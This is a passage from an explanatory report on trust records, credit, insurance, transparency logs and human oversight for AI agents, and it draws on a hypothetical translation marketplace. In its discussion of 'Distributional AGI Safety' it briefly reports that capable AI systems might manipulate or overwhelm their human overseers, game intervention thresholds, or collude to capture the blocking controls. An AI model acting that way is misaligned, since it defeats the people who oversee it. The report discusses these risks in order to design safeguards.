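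A safer system would treat complaints about quality differently from signs of immediate danger. If an agent started copying files it did not need, the system should cancel its access at once. If customers complained about its translations, the system could stop it from taking new work, let it finish reversible jobs under supervision, and give it a person to appeal to. The importer could also renew the terminology agent's permission directly.

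In AgentValve, a false complaint does damage roughly in proportion to what the accuser has spent. To attack honest agents through the network, a dishonest buyer first has to pay some of them and approve their work. A later false complaint removes the same amount from each link on its path, including the attacker's own. The paper proves that this can destroy honest capacity equal to at most the attacker's total payments to honest agents times one less than the maximum path length. With a maximum of six links, $100 of payments can destroy at most $500 of capacity.

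That is still a cheap attack, because the attacker keeps whatever it bought and may get a refund. The attacker could also choose which links to target. In the Ethereum network, removing the 81 most important links disconnected 66 per cent of the pairs that had a path, compared with 13 per cent for 81 links chosen at random.

### Lending to agents

At least one company offered credit to agents in 2026. ClawCredit, from t54, lets an agent buy from services that accept x402 payments and pay later:

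1. The agent registers with an invitation code and submits the program code that makes its decisions, along with its prompts and a transcript of a recent session.
2. t54 sets a credit limit in dollars, based on this audit and on how the agent uses the service.
3. For each purchase, t54's software collects a record of the agent's reasoning, and t54 approves or rejects the payment.
4. If t54 approves it, t54 pays the merchant in a stablecoin.
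5. A person repays t54 through a website. The agent can only send reminders.

Most of this evidence shows how the agent works, and only its history of purchases and repayments is a trust record in the usual sense. The credit also depends on a person's willingness to repay, which an audit of the agent's code can't establish. A plausible reason for a purchase is also weak evidence, because language models can easily write one.

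The borrower gives up some privacy. If the importer's buying agent applied, its transcripts might include the supply contract. ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for agents, marked version 1.0.0 of t54's add-on as suspicious after a security scan. The add-on may be harmless, but an owner should know what it collects before installing it.

t54's *ClawCredit SDK for Open Claw*, the guide to its developer kit, names a risk engine called Trustline as part of this assessment. Trustline can also score the party that receives a payment. According to HKU SPACE's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments*, it checks the payment address's history on the blockchain, the website, the service's presence on social media and whether the service is running. It then combines the four results into a risk score. These checks could catch a hastily built fake shop, but a bad translator with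 a good website would pass.

Clawrence lends against collateral on a test version of the Celo blockchain. An agent deposits a digital asset and borrows USDC, a dollar stablecoin. The agent's score, from 0 to 100, depends on whether it repaid past loans, how long it held them and how much of its credit it used. Older evidence counts for less. Clawrence writes each new score to ERC-8004's Reputation Registry, where other lenders could read it. Those lenders should be cautious, because a borrower has much less to lose on a test network.

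### Insuring the work

An underwriter accepts a risk in return for a fee, called a premium. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard (ARS), a set of rules for payments, claims and compensation. Two of the researchers work for t54, so they have a commercial interest in this market.

ARS protects customers differently depending on what they risk before they can check the result. If they risk only the fee, an escrow account holds the payment until someone has checked the work. If the agent needs the customer's money first, for example to trade currencies, the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter. The underwriter may require the agent's provider to post collateral, and it compensates the customer if a failure named in the agreement occurs.

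This division underestimates some losses. Hua and colleagues give tax filing as an example of a job that risks only the fee, but they also note that a mistake can lead to penalties and legal disputes. Likewise, escrow would refund the importer for a bad translation if someone noticed in time, but it would not cover a lawsuit over the liability clause.

An underwriter uses an agent's trust record to estimate its chance of failure, which affects the premium. Suppose an agent will trade $10,000, and the underwriter estimates from its record that it has a 2 per cent chance of losing it all. The expected loss is $200, and a 25 per cent margin brings the premium to $250. If the agent faked its record and the real chance is 20 per cent, the expected loss is $2,000, and the underwriter bears most of the extra loss. An underwriter therefore has a stronger reason to check the record than a rating body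 paid by sellers does.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, would price each job using a log of the agent's actions, the customer's situation and the terms of the policy. Their formula is:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × average payout

Here p is the chance of a claim, v reflects how clearly the evidence ties the loss to the agent, and ρ is the share of the loss that the customer keeps. The payout is the loss above the deductible, up to the policy's limit. If a failure would cost the importer $50,000 and the policy has a $5,000 deductible and a $30,000 limit, the payout is $30,000. With p at 2 per cent, v at 0.9 and ρ at 10 per cent, the expected claim is $486.

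The same calculation can determine when a person should step in. A $40 review is worth paying for if it cuts the expected claim from $486 to $86. This is a better basis for compulsory oversight than a score alone because it accounts for the size of the possible loss and the cost of the review. When Xu and colleagues applied this kind of rule to 1,000 real logs from coding agents, the average of the worst 5 per cent of estimated losses fell by 72 per cent.

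Those losses were estimates, not paid claims. In a simulated set of 25,000 jobs, the method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but the losses there also came from written rules. The results on 5,000 real coding sessions were less impressive. The method ranked a session that failed as riskier than one that did not fail about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

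Agents that share a model can also fail together. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a faulty model update raises the average claim from $100 to $10,000. The expected claim is $199, but the standard deviation is about $985 per policy, and selling more policies does not reduce it. Xu and colleagues suggest limits, exclusions, reinsurance or public support for such losses.

### Who bears the loss?

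According to Xu and colleagues, the companies that provide agents often refuse liability for the wider damage their agents cause, so customers bear the cost of that damage. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that at certain points in a long chain of delegation, an agent should either accept full liability for everything below it or stop and ask a human for new authority. If Agent B accepted liability, the importer could claim compensation from it for the terminology agent's mistakes, provided Agent B or its owner could pay.

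The arrangements described above divide losses differently:

| Arrangement | Who loses first | Who loses next | Stage in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentValve* | The buyer | Nobody else | Prototype on a local test blockchain |
| ClawCredit, from t54 | The person who owes the money | Apparently t54, if that person does not pay | Open by invitation |
| Clawrence | The borrower, through its collateral | The lender, if the collateral is not enough | Test network |
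| ARS, from Hua and colleagues | The provider, through any collateral | The underwriter | Specification, software and simulation |
| Policy modelled by Xu and colleagues | The customer, up to the deductible | Mainly the insurer, up to the limit | Simulation |

The second entry for ClawCredit is an inference, based on t54 paying merchants before anyone repays it. Neither t54 nor Clawrence gives a default rate in its service descriptions, and there appear to be no public default figures for loans to agents. Xu and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that histories of settled insurance claims for AI agents did not yet exist either. Outsiders therefore can't check whether agents with higher credit scores repay more often, or whether any of the proposed premiums would cover the losses.

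## What must be published so that others can check a score?

Outsiders could test t54's credit limits if t54 published every limit it set and whether the borrower later repaid, but they would still not know how t54 calculated the limits. Each kind of check needs different information. A record keeper can let others inspect its evidence, its formula, the history of scores it has issued, and the decisions based on those scores.

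### What each disclosure lets an outsider detect

| What the record keeper publishes | What an outsider can detect | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Duplicate ratings, or one reviewer who rates thousands of agents | How the keeper turned the ratings into a score |
| Formula | Flaws in the rule itself | Whether the keeper followed the rule |
| Evidence and formula | A score that does not follow from the rule | False ratings and missing ones |
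| History of scores | Silent revisions, and scores that fail to predict later work | Why a score changed |
| Decisions | Unequal treatment of agents with the same score | Whether the score was right |

Recomputation means running the published formula on the published evidence. Suppose a rating body publishes Agent B's 40 ratings, 36 good and 4 bad, and says that it uses the Beta method without forgetting. Anyone can calculate that the score should be 0.88. If the rating body published 0.80, it made a mistake or broke its own rule.

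A signature, such as the one *AGTP-TRUST* requires on every score, would only stop the rating body from later denying that it issued the 0.80, and would not reveal the error.

To recompute a score, outsiders also need the complete rule and the complete data. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the same forty ratings give Agent B a score of 0.91 if the four complaints came first and 0.63 if they came last. If a rating body published the totals without the order, outsiders could not tell which score was correct.

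The history of scores allows a different test, one that doesn't require the formula. If Beta scores are accurate, about one in ten of the next jobs by agents scoring 0.9 will go badly. If three in ten do, the scores are too generous, whatever the reason. The decisions based on the scores matter too, because a marketplace can treat agents unfairly even when every score is correct. It might require 0.85 and still turn Agent B away, while admitting a rival with 0.83.

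Ratings are harder to check when they come from a judge, such as a language model. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) proposes rerunning a benchmark's own grader on agents' saved outputs to find recorded scores that the grader does not reproduce. The method reports any difference beside the original score, which it leaves unchanged. It requires the saved record of each run, access to the grader's logic, and outputs that software can read offline. For Agent B's ratings to be checked this way, a rating body would have to keep the contracts, the translations and the judge's instructions.

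Two honest judges may still disagree about the same translation. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) calls for studies that give several verifiers the same task, evidence and policy to see whether they reach the same result. Until someone runs such studies for a given kind of work, disagreement between two judges is weak evidence of misconduct.

### A system that outsiders have recomputed

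Community Notes, on the social network X, is the best evidence that recomputation is practical. Users write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes, and an algorithm identifies the notes that people with different views find helpful. X publishes the notes, the ratings, each note's status history and the code. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) used the unmodified code to recalculate the scores of individual notes. *Request a Note* (2025) describes a replication in which 99.7 per cent of note statuses matched those X had assigned.

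That is a very good match, though it may be less good for helpful notes, which matter most. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports that only 8.2 per cent of notes counted as helpful in May 2025. If every mismatch involved a helpful note, the error rate among those notes would be roughly 4 per cent. The replication shows that a large live system can publish enough for strangers to reproduce its results, but it doesn't test whether the notes are accurate.

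### How a transparency log works

Recomputation fails if the record keeper can quietly change the evidence beforehand. An append-only log guards against this, and the internet already relies on one kind. Websites prove who they are with certificates, and public logs record those certificates so that a site's owner can spot one that it never requested. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe the method and illustrate it with a log of seven entries. Here the entries are seven records of Agent B's jobs:

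```
               root
            /        \
       H1234          H567
       /   \          /   \
    H12     H34    H56     H7
    / \     / \    / \
  H1   H2 H3  H4 H5   H6
```

1. The log computes a hash of each record, H1 to H7.
2. It joins neighbouring hashes and hashes them again, so H1 and H2 produce H12.
3. It repeats this until one hash remains, the root, which depends on every record.
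4. It signs the root along with the number of records.

Suppose Agent B wants to prove that its fourth job is in the log. It gives the importer's agent the record and the hashes H3, H12 and H567. The importer's agent hashes the record to get H4, combines it with H3 to get H34, adds H12 to get H1234, and adds H567 to get a root. If this root matches the signed one, the record is in the log. This is called an inclusion proof, and for a million records it needs about 20 hashes. *Right to History* (2026), which describes a log of agents' actions, cites earlier work in which a 3 KB proof was enough for 80 million events.

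A consistency proof shows that nobody has changed the earlier records. When the log held four records, its root was H1234, and the importer's agent saved a copy. The log now supplies H567, and the agent combines it with H1234 and compares the result with the new root. If anyone had altered, removed or reordered any of the first four records, the roots would not match.

An operator can deceive readers even when both proofs succeed. It could keep two logs, one with a complaint about Agent B and one without, and show them to different buyers. Laurie and colleagues therefore say that readers must treat each log as a trusted third party unless some other mechanism detects the conflicting versions. Readers could compare the signed roots they have received, or the operator could publish each root on a public blockchain, where everyone would see the same one.

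The Agent Name Service keeps this kind of log for agents, and Courtney, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)*, expect competing services to calculate their own scores from it. But the log records only what an agent's owner declared and when. If the owner changes the model without registering a new version, the log won't show the change. Reports of disputes and completed sales come from outside the log, so checking it could confirm Agent B's identity but not the basis of its score.

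The rules for accepting entries must be published too. An IETF standard published in June 2026 requires a log's operator to record these rules in the log and to give auditors enough information to repeat the checks on every entry it accepted. Auditors could then catch an operator that let in a forged statement, but not one that wrongly rejected the importer's complaint, because a rejected complaint never becomes an entry. The importer would have to keep its signed complaint and submit it to another log.

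### What a log misses

The most serious gap in a public log is that it can contain false evidence. If a rival files three invented complaints about Agent B, others can use the log to check that the complaints exist and haven't been altered since, but not that they are true. According to the IETF standard, transparency does not prevent dishonest statements, but it makes their authors accountable. That helps only if someone can identify the author and has a reason to investigate.

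One remedy is to require both sides to sign each record. *TrustChain Trust* (2026), an Internet-Draft, builds scores on records that one party proposes and the other agrees to. A rival could not then invent a job that Agent B never did. But Agent B could refuse to sign an honest complaint, and two accomplices could sign anything. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes receipts attested by the receiver of an agent's action, so the receiver decides whether to sign instead of the agent. A fair system would probably require two signatures to prove that a job took place, but only one to complain about it.

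Events that nobody records are harder to find. If Agent B abandons a difficult contract and the customer doesn't report it, no entry is ever made, so a proof can't show that one is missing. A record keeper could catch some of these cases by logging each job when it starts, so that jobs without an outcome stand out, but it would still miss jobs that the parties arranged elsewhere.

Even a complete log is useful only if someone reads it. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes twelve certificates that an authority called Fina issued without permission for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses. The first dated from February 2024, and all twelve appeared in public logs. Cloudflare runs such logs and alerts its customers to suspicious certificates, but it did not notice these until outsiders pointed them out in September 2025.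 Its software sent no alerts for numerical addresses, its filters could not handle the volume, and it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains.

Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal testing, and Cloudflare found no evidence of an attack. Cloudflare called the discovery lucky, because most programs that use this address accept certificates that do not appear in any log. A three-person translation firm is unlikely to watch its records more closely than Cloudflare did, so it would need a monitoring service. Buyers would also have to refuse any score that did not appear in a log.

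### The proposal in "Trust Without Trusting"

Kroehl's *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) goes furthest towards letting strangers rerun a record keeper's work. Kroehl's company, MolTrust, has run a registry for agents since March 2026. The paper starts from the fact that marketplaces and consortia can decide in private whom to admit. Kroehl would let them keep that power but wants others to be able to check how they use it.

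The data would go into permanent storage, and several blockchains would each hold its root hash and its location. This is what Kroehl means by anchoring. Anyone with access could download the data, check it against the hash, and test five conditions about the parties that rely on the system:

| Condition | Test network | Planned for real use |
|---|---|---|
| Time since the operator fixed the thresholds, with no valid veto | 31 days | 31 days |
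| Parties that pass a filter for fake identities | At least 11 | At least 101 |
| Independent clusters of parties | At least 3 | At least 4 |
| Limit on one party's share of the voting weight | 10% | 10% |
| Limit on one cluster's share | 34% or higher | 33% |

The result is positive only if all five conditions hold. An attacker with a thousand fake parties could meet the second condition if the filter failed, but would also have to spread them over several clusters and wait 31 days without anyone objecting. Because the test is a fixed calculation, nobody has a special right to announce the result.

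The conditions have weaknesses. With the planned settings, the requirement for four clusters adds nothing, because three clusters with at most 33 per cent each can hold only 99 per cent of the weight. The four clusters can also be very unequal. If every party has the same weight, 101 parties in groups of 33, 33, 33 and 2 would pass. In the published calculation, a veto from any party that passes the filter blocks a positive result, so one hostile member could block a result that everyone else supports.

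Two parties belong to the same cluster, and so don't count as independent, if their endorsers overlap by 0.8 or more. If overlap is measured in the usual way, as shared endorsers divided by the total number of distinct endorsers, two parties with ten endorsers each and eight in common would score 8/12, or 0.67, and count as independent. An attacker could make related parties look independent by varying their endorsers slightly. Kroehl says that the thresholds are rules of thumb and that nobody has tested them against a determined attack.

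More importantly, none of the five conditions involves checking an agent's score or comparing a decision about a particular agent with a rule. A marketplace could wrongly reject Agent B even if all five were met. MolTrust signs verdicts on individual actions, and others can recompute those verdicts from the agent's written authority. In Kroehl's example, an agent may place orders of up to 250,000 USDC between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and only with partners that score at least 60. If the software refused a partner with a score of 58, an outsider could confirm that it had applied the rule. But MolTrust's registry calculates the score, using a formula that a MolTrust specification (2026) describes as combining endorsements with records of past dealings. An outsider would need all of those inputs to check that the score should be 58.

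MolTrust's *Trust Without Trusting* (2026), a blog post about the paper, compares recomputation to video replay in sport, which lets spectators check the referee's call. The main limitation is also similar, since recomputation can use only the data that were recorded, just as a replay can show only what the cameras recorded.

Kroehl acknowledges that much of the system is unfinished. One organisation runs the registry, which holds only dozens of agents and endorsements. The calculation runs on a test network, but MolTrust has not yet built the register of relying parties or the anchoring on several blockchains that real use would require. The goal is for anyone to be able to recompute the result, but in the first phase only parties that sign a data-processing contract could do so. A newcomer would also need a recent reference point that it could trust.

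No outside team appears to have tested the five conditions. Kroehl lists an independent security audit as future work. Two external programs have checked some of MolTrust's signed records, but those checks only tested whether other software can read and verify the records.

### Does a public formula help cheats?

A public formula lets a cheat calculate exactly what to fake, as Agent B's owner could with ten ratings of 100. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* tested X's Community Notes algorithm on invented ratings and found that a small fraction of bad raters could keep helpful notes from appearing. Because the algorithm is public, an attacker could run the same test.

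The same openness lets defenders find the weakness before attackers do. In *Gaming Consensus* (2026), researchers from Stanford and X used the public code and data to look for ways to manipulate the system in a simulation. X put defences in place before they published. Outsiders cannot run these tests on Meta's or TikTok's systems because neither company gives them access to its data or algorithms. A secret formula may slow cheats down, but they can still learn a lot by submitting fake ratings and watching how the score changes.

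Publishing the formula is the better default. If a formula is safe only while it stays secret, the rating body should assume that someone will work it out.

Stone's safety prompts can reasonably be kept secret, but the rating body could still let others check them later. It could publish a hash of the prompts and the marking rules before the test, then release both when it retires them. Outsiders could then confirm that it had not changed the test after seeing the results, and the agents' owners could check their marks.

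### Can others check a score without seeing clients' business?

The evidence behind Agent B's score includes who bought legal translations and when. If this evidence were published, a competitor who saw that the importer had ordered a translation of a forty-page Portuguese supply contract could guess that the importer was changing suppliers. Agent B's customers might reasonably refuse to leave ratings if doing so made their purchases public.

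A log can store a hash of each record while the parties keep the record itself, as the IETF standard allows for sensitive material. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a log of agents' actions that can prove its consistency without revealing the entries. But a plain hash protects a short record poorly. If a rating consists of a known customer, a known agent, a date and a number from 0 to 100, a competitor can hash every plausible combination until one matches.

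Kroehl's design avoids this by mixing a secret key into the hash of each relying party's identity, which makes guessing impractical for anyone without the key. The number and timing of entries can still reveal information, and so can totals. If Agent B's published record goes from 36 good jobs out of 40 to 36 out of 41, anyone who knows who the latest customer was can tell that it complained.

Several forms of partial disclosure are possible:

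- Each customer checks that its own rating is in the log. If enough customers do this, the record keeper cannot safely omit complaints, and nobody has to see anyone else's rating.
- An auditor sees all the evidence under a confidentiality agreement and reports whether it reproduced the score. Everyone else has to trust the auditor.
- The record keeper publishes totals for each kind of work, but only after enough new ratings have arrived to hide individual ones.
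- The record keeper supplies a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that a statement is true which reveals nothing else.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a rating body could show that Agent B's score of 0.88 follows from forty hidden ratings whose hashes are in the log. The importer would not learn who the forty customers were. It also would not learn whether they existed, because the proof covers only the arithmetic, not the truth of the ratings. Kroehl plans to use such proofs in a later phase but has not built it. For now, combining an auditor with checks by individual customers looks most practical, and it needs no new cryptography.

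### Correcting a record that nobody can delete

If the record keeper establishes that the three complaints about Agent B were false, it cannot remove them from an append-only log, but it can add an entry that marks them as withdrawn. Similarly, under the IETF standard, whoever issued a statement registers a new one about the same subject when the facts change. If the complaints had lowered Agent B's score from 0.88 to 0.82, the correction should restore it to 0.88, and the history should show both changes.

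An annotation works only if everyone reads it. A buyer might have saved the score of 0.82, or a rival might circulate the original complaint and its inclusion proof, both authentic, without the correction. Buyers should therefore ask for every entry about an agent, and the record keeper should notify anyone who recently received the wrong score.

Some information should be deleted altogether. A complaint might name an employee or quote a confidential clause, and European data-protection law gives people a right to have personal data erased in some circumstances. If the log holds only a keyed hash, the record keeper can delete the text and destroy the key, and nobody can then connect the remaining hash to a person. Kroehl says this reconciles a permanent log with the right to erasure. But if a past score depended on the deleted text, outsiders may no longer be able to recompute that score.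 The record keeper could ask an auditor to confirm the score before deleting anything.

### What credit-reporting law offers

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which Congress passed in 1970, is a useful model because it gives rights to the person on record and not only to the firms that buy the reports:

| What a person can do under the Act | The equivalent for Agent B's owner |
|---|---|
| See the file, the sources of the information and who recently obtained a report | Read the ratings and learn which buyers looked them up |
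| Receive a notice after a refusal based on a report, and ask for a free copy | Learn which rating body's score led a marketplace to reject Agent B |
| Dispute an entry, which the credit bureau must usually investigate within 30 days | Challenge the rival's three complaints |
| Have the bureau correct or delete anything inaccurate, incomplete or impossible to verify | Have the complaints marked as withdrawn and left out of the score |
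| Add a short statement if the dispute remains unresolved | Attach its own account of the job |

The notice of refusal may be the most valuable of these for an agent, because Agent B's owner can't dispute a score if it never learns that a buyer used one. The Act also puts duties on whoever supplied the information, so a lender that reported a false debt must investigate once the bureau passes on the dispute. A customer that rated an agent could have a similar duty to produce some evidence. Most negative information must also leave a person's report after seven years, whereas a permanent log would keep it.

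Under the Act, a person can request their credit score and the main factors that lowered it, but the bureau can keep its formula secret. The person can therefore correct the inputs but can't recompute the score to check it. A law for agents' records could require enough disclosure for others to recompute a score.

Neither Agent B nor a company that owns it could invoke the Act, which protects consumers and defines a consumer as an individual. The Act generally would not cover a person who owned Agent B in a dispute over the agent's business record, because it deals with reports used for purposes such as personal credit, insurance and employment. The owner might have a claim if a lender used Agent B's record to refuse the owner a personal loan, but Congress did not write the Act with such records in mind.

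For now, the owner's rights would have to come mainly from a contract with the marketplace or rating body. The contract could let Agent B file disputes automatically on its owner's behalf, as long as the rating body could dismiss frivolous ones, as credit bureaus can. It should also set much shorter deadlines, because a 30-day investigation would not help a translator that has lost access to a job due this evening. The rating body could immediately mark the complaints as disputed and publish the score both with and without them until a person has reviewed the case.

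## Where should human authority over the record keeper sit?

If a rating body marks the complaints about Agent B as disputed until a person has reviewed them, it matters who employs that person. A reviewer on the rating body's staff may be reluctant to find that its score was wrong, and a reviewer chosen by Agent B's owner would lean toward finding it wrong. A reviewer also corrects only one case at a time, so if the scoring formula treats all legal translators unfairly, somebody needs the power to change it.

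### Five points where people can decide

People can set the rules, approve changes to the formula, order or lift an exclusion, hear appeals, and suspend the record keeper.

Setting the rules means deciding what a score is for, which evidence counts and what a low score can lead to. These choices determine who is harmed by mistakes. For example, a marketplace that turns away every agent below 0.85 protects its buyers but excludes newcomers, who start at 0.5 under the Beta method.

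A change to the scoring formula can damage an agent's reputation as much as an accusation can, even if it looks like routine maintenance. Suppose a rating body switches from no forgetting to a forgetting factor of 0.9. If Agent B's four complaints are its most recent ratings, its score falls from 0.88 to 0.63 without any new complaints. Whoever approves such a change should first see the results of running the new formula on old records, with a list of the agents whose scores would change most.

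Ordering an exclusion and lifting one are separate decisions. Software can order one within seconds, which is necessary when someone has hijacked an agent. Lifting it requires a judgement about whether the danger was real, and taking a few minutes to make that judgement does much less harm than the same delay in ordering the exclusion.

An appeal is a review of whether the record keeper treated one agent correctly. Suspension is for cases where nobody can rely on the record keeper at all, for instance after an attacker has stolen its signing key. Suspension is hard to use because suspending the only record keeper would leave buyers without new scores. Buyers therefore need to know in advance what to do, such as accepting older scores with a lower payment limit.

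### Who could hold each power?

The agents' principals know their own cases best, but they are also parties to them. They could vote on the rules as a group, although owners of established agents would have a reason to favour rules that reward long records, which would disadvantage newcomers such as Agent C.

The record keeper's operator is the only candidate that can act within minutes, because it has the evidence and staff on duty. But it is a poor judge of appeals against its own scores. An independent auditor is better placed to hear those appeals, though its findings are binding only if a contract or law makes them so. An auditor that depends on the operator's fees also has an incentive to be lenient, just as bond-rating agencies do when issuers pay them.

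Regulators and courts can overrule an operator that ignores its auditor, but they are slow and have no power outside their jurisdiction. They would also struggle to suspend a public blockchain, though they could order a company that computes scores from the blockchain to stop publishing them.

The following division is an untested suggestion. It gives urgent decisions to whoever can act fastest and lets someone more independent overrule those decisions.

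| Decision | Time available | Who decides first | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the rules | Months | Representatives of buyers and agents' owners | Regulators and courts |
| Change the formula | Weeks | The operator, after publishing a trial run | An independent auditor |
| Order an exclusion | Seconds | The operator's software | The operator's staff on duty |
| Lift an exclusion | Minutes to hours | The operator's staff on duty | An independent reviewer |
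| Hear an appeal | Hours to days | A reviewer outside the scoring team | Courts |
| Suspend the record keeper | Hours | The auditor, for a short fixed period | Regulators and courts |

When a coordinating agent keeps the scores, the operator and the principal may be the same firm. The importer could then hold most of these powers over its own coordinator, but an outside translator that the coordinator had stopped calling would have nobody independent to turn to.

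### Block first and review afterwards

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev and colleagues, December 2025, since revised) proposes that software block an agent almost immediately after it breaches trust. The software could revoke the agent's identity credentials, freeze its stake and flag its entire transaction history for investigation. For disturbances that involve many agents, the paper suggests starting with milder steps, such as higher transaction charges or a limit on how often the fastest agents can act, and pausing all non-essential market activity as the last step. Each halt would automatically send the problem for analysis, and full operation would resume only after someone had classified it.

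They also ask for a safe way to restart agents when an interruption turns out to be unwarranted. That would help Agent B if the accusation was false, but it would not recover a contract Agent B lost in the meantime.

In this design, people would oversee markets through several independent bodies with the authority to investigate and intervene. Their certified professionals would have the training, the tools and a clear route for passing on serious cases. Because there are several bodies, an operator could not escape scrutiny by winning over just one.

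In the same paper, Tomašev and colleagues doubt that people could keep up. Agents may interact far more often than overseers can follow, and a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate the people who approve its actions. They suggest giving overseers certified software to help them and protecting them from manipulation and information overload. They also raise the possibility that weaker AI systems could watch stronger ones, but say this needs more research. Agent A's owner could overwhelm a record keeper's appeals desk in a similar way, by filing thousands of trivial appeals while urgent ones waited.

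Their recommendation to hide the exact conditions that trigger an intervention conflicts with open rules. They would hide them because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below a known threshold. But if Agent B's owner cannot see the threshold, the owner cannot check whether Agent B crossed it. As a compromise, an auditor could see the thresholds and confirm after each block that the software had followed a rule already in force.

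Central control carries its own risk, because whoever captures the identity registry and the blocking software could switch off the safeguards or turn them against honest agents. Tomašev and colleagues warn that a powerful human interest or a group of AI agents could take control in this way. They want a balance between central and decentralised governance, with governors who remain accountable and incorruptible, but they do not explain who would choose the governors or how anyone could remove them. They report no trial of the framework and acknowledge that many of its measures are not yet fully developed.

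### Dividing the powers among institutions

The working paper *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, March 2026) makes the division of powers its central safeguard. Ruan objects to systems in which one agent plans a job, carries it out and judges the result, and proposes separate branches for writing the terms of a job, doing the work and checking it before release. For a record keeper, this would mean that different people write the scoring formula, compute the scores and hear appeals.

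In Ruan's design, agencies would rate agents' reputations, and a separate body would audit those agencies for inflated ratings, conflicts of interest and inconsistent standards. Regulators similarly began to oversee credit rating agencies more closely after the 2008 financial crisis. Ruan is more specific on this point than Hood, who wants outsiders to govern rating bodies but has not designed an institution to do it.

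The paper is weaker on who oversees the auditor. Final authority would rest with a human board of core scientists and directors of the NetX Foundation. The foundation, where Ruan works, is promoting the system, so its own leadership would make the final judgment on whether the system was working. The paper's own principle is that overseers and the institutions they oversee should occupy different parts of the structure, yet it places the rating agencies and their auditor in the same part, under the same board.

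Ruan acknowledges that nobody has proved the chain of auditors ends in a well-defined authority, and lists a proof as future work. Even a proof would tell the importer only that the chain ended at the board, not that the board was honest. Ruan mentions public reporting, challenges from civil society and review by regulators as possible outside checks, but leaves open whether they would be enough.

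Disputes raise a similar problem. A jury would hear them, and reputation would affect a person's or agent's chance of serving on it. A rating agency that inflated its friends' reputations could influence who judged complaints against it. Choosing jurors without regard to reputation would remove that influence but make it easier for someone with many fake identities to pack the jury.

The paper's main example is an imagined bank settlement with 847 payment orders. Software sets aside six orders for people to review and lets the rest proceed. A person would also review any batch worth more than €50 million and step in after more than three automatic freezes within 20 minutes. Two of three authorised staff members could stop everything. These triggers are sensible because they reserve people's time for large sums and unusual events. But Ruan invented the case to illustrate the design, so it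 provides no evidence that software would pick the right six orders.

The system would eventually have more than sixty governing institutions. Their running costs are meant to stay below 5 per cent of transaction value within a single company and below 12 per cent in a global market, where a $100 translation could carry up to $12 in costs. These targets are untested. A small rating body could adopt the most useful part of the idea more cheaply by keeping its appeals staff separate from its scoring team and letting its customers choose the auditor.

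### Letting buyers choose whom to trust

Another view is that nobody needs to govern a record keeper, because buyers can leave one they distrust. Hood's specification and ERC-8004 both partly rely on this, since they let buyers choose their own rating bodies or reviewers.

Letting buyers choose among rating bodies has advantages. There is no central office to capture, and a careless rating body loses customers without a regulator having to prove that it broke a rule. Buyers can also choose according to their needs, so the importer might use a strict rating body for contracts and a lenient one for menus.

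But choice corrects overly generous ratings much better than overly harsh ones. Buyers notice when they hire an overrated translator, but they never hire the underrated ones, so they have no reason to complain. Harsh ratings harm Agent B's owner, who did not choose the rating body and cannot leave it while the main marketplaces use it.

Governments could take a middle course by setting public safety goals and licensing private auditors and insurers to compete at enforcing them, an idea Tomašev and colleagues take from earlier work on "regulatory markets". A licence could require a rating body to hear appeals, which competition for buyers would not do. Bond-rating agencies competed on leniency, and the licensing authority would still have to stop overseers from doing the same.

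### How many reviewers would it take?

Suppose a record keeper changes 100,000 scores a day, owners appeal against 1 per cent of the changes, and each appeal takes 20 minutes to review:

100,000 × 0.01 × 20 minutes = 20,000 minutes, or about 333 hours

If each person reviews for eight hours a day, the record keeper needs about 42 reviewers on duty every day. With a five-day work week, it has to employ 59.

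The next table compares this with other ways of using people's time. The figures for samples and severe cases are assumptions. A case is severe if an agent has lost access to work or money, and each severe case gets a full hour of a person's time.

| What people review | Cases a day | Time per case | Reviewers on duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score change | 100,000 | 20 minutes | 4,167 |
| Every appeal | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 42 |
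| A random sample of changes | 200 | 20 minutes | 9 |
| Severe cases only | 50 | 1 hour | 7 |

Reviewing every change would cost far more than most small jobs could support, and it could easily become a formality.

Reviewing every appeal helps the agents that ask for it, but it misses scores that are too high, since no owner appeals those. The number of appeals is also unpredictable, because an agent can file one automatically at almost no cost. If half the changes lowered a score and every affected agent appealed, the record keeper would need more than 2,000 reviewers. A deposit that the owner gets back after a reasonable appeal would discourage agents from appealing every lowered score.

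A random sample covers generous and harsh scores alike. If 2 per cent of changes are wrong, 200 checks a day will find about four mistakes. That corrects very few of that day's 2,000 wrong scores, but over a month it gives a good estimate of the error rate, to within about 0.4 percentage points. Random sampling is a poor way to find rare faults. If a bug affected only 50 of the day's changes, the sample would have about a one in ten chance of including any of them.

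Human decisions are most valuable in severe cases, because a wrong exclusion can cost an owner its whole income. But software has to identify those cases, and a small score change can have a severe effect. A loss of 0.05 points, for example, might push an agent below the minimum score for its largest marketplace. The record keeper should therefore define severity by the effect on the agent rather than the size of the score change.

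A small staff would probably do best to review samples and severe cases, which would take 15 reviewers on these assumptions. Software could settle many of the remaining appeals by rerunning the formula or checking for a missing signature. Disputes about quality would be harder. Nobody can compare a forty-page contract with its translation in 20 minutes, so the record keeper would need a few bilingual specialists with much more time for each case.

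### When a score is already a decision

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected the German credit bureau SCHUFA's argument that it only supplies information and the buyers decide. A rating body might use the same argument to claim that it needs no reviewers.

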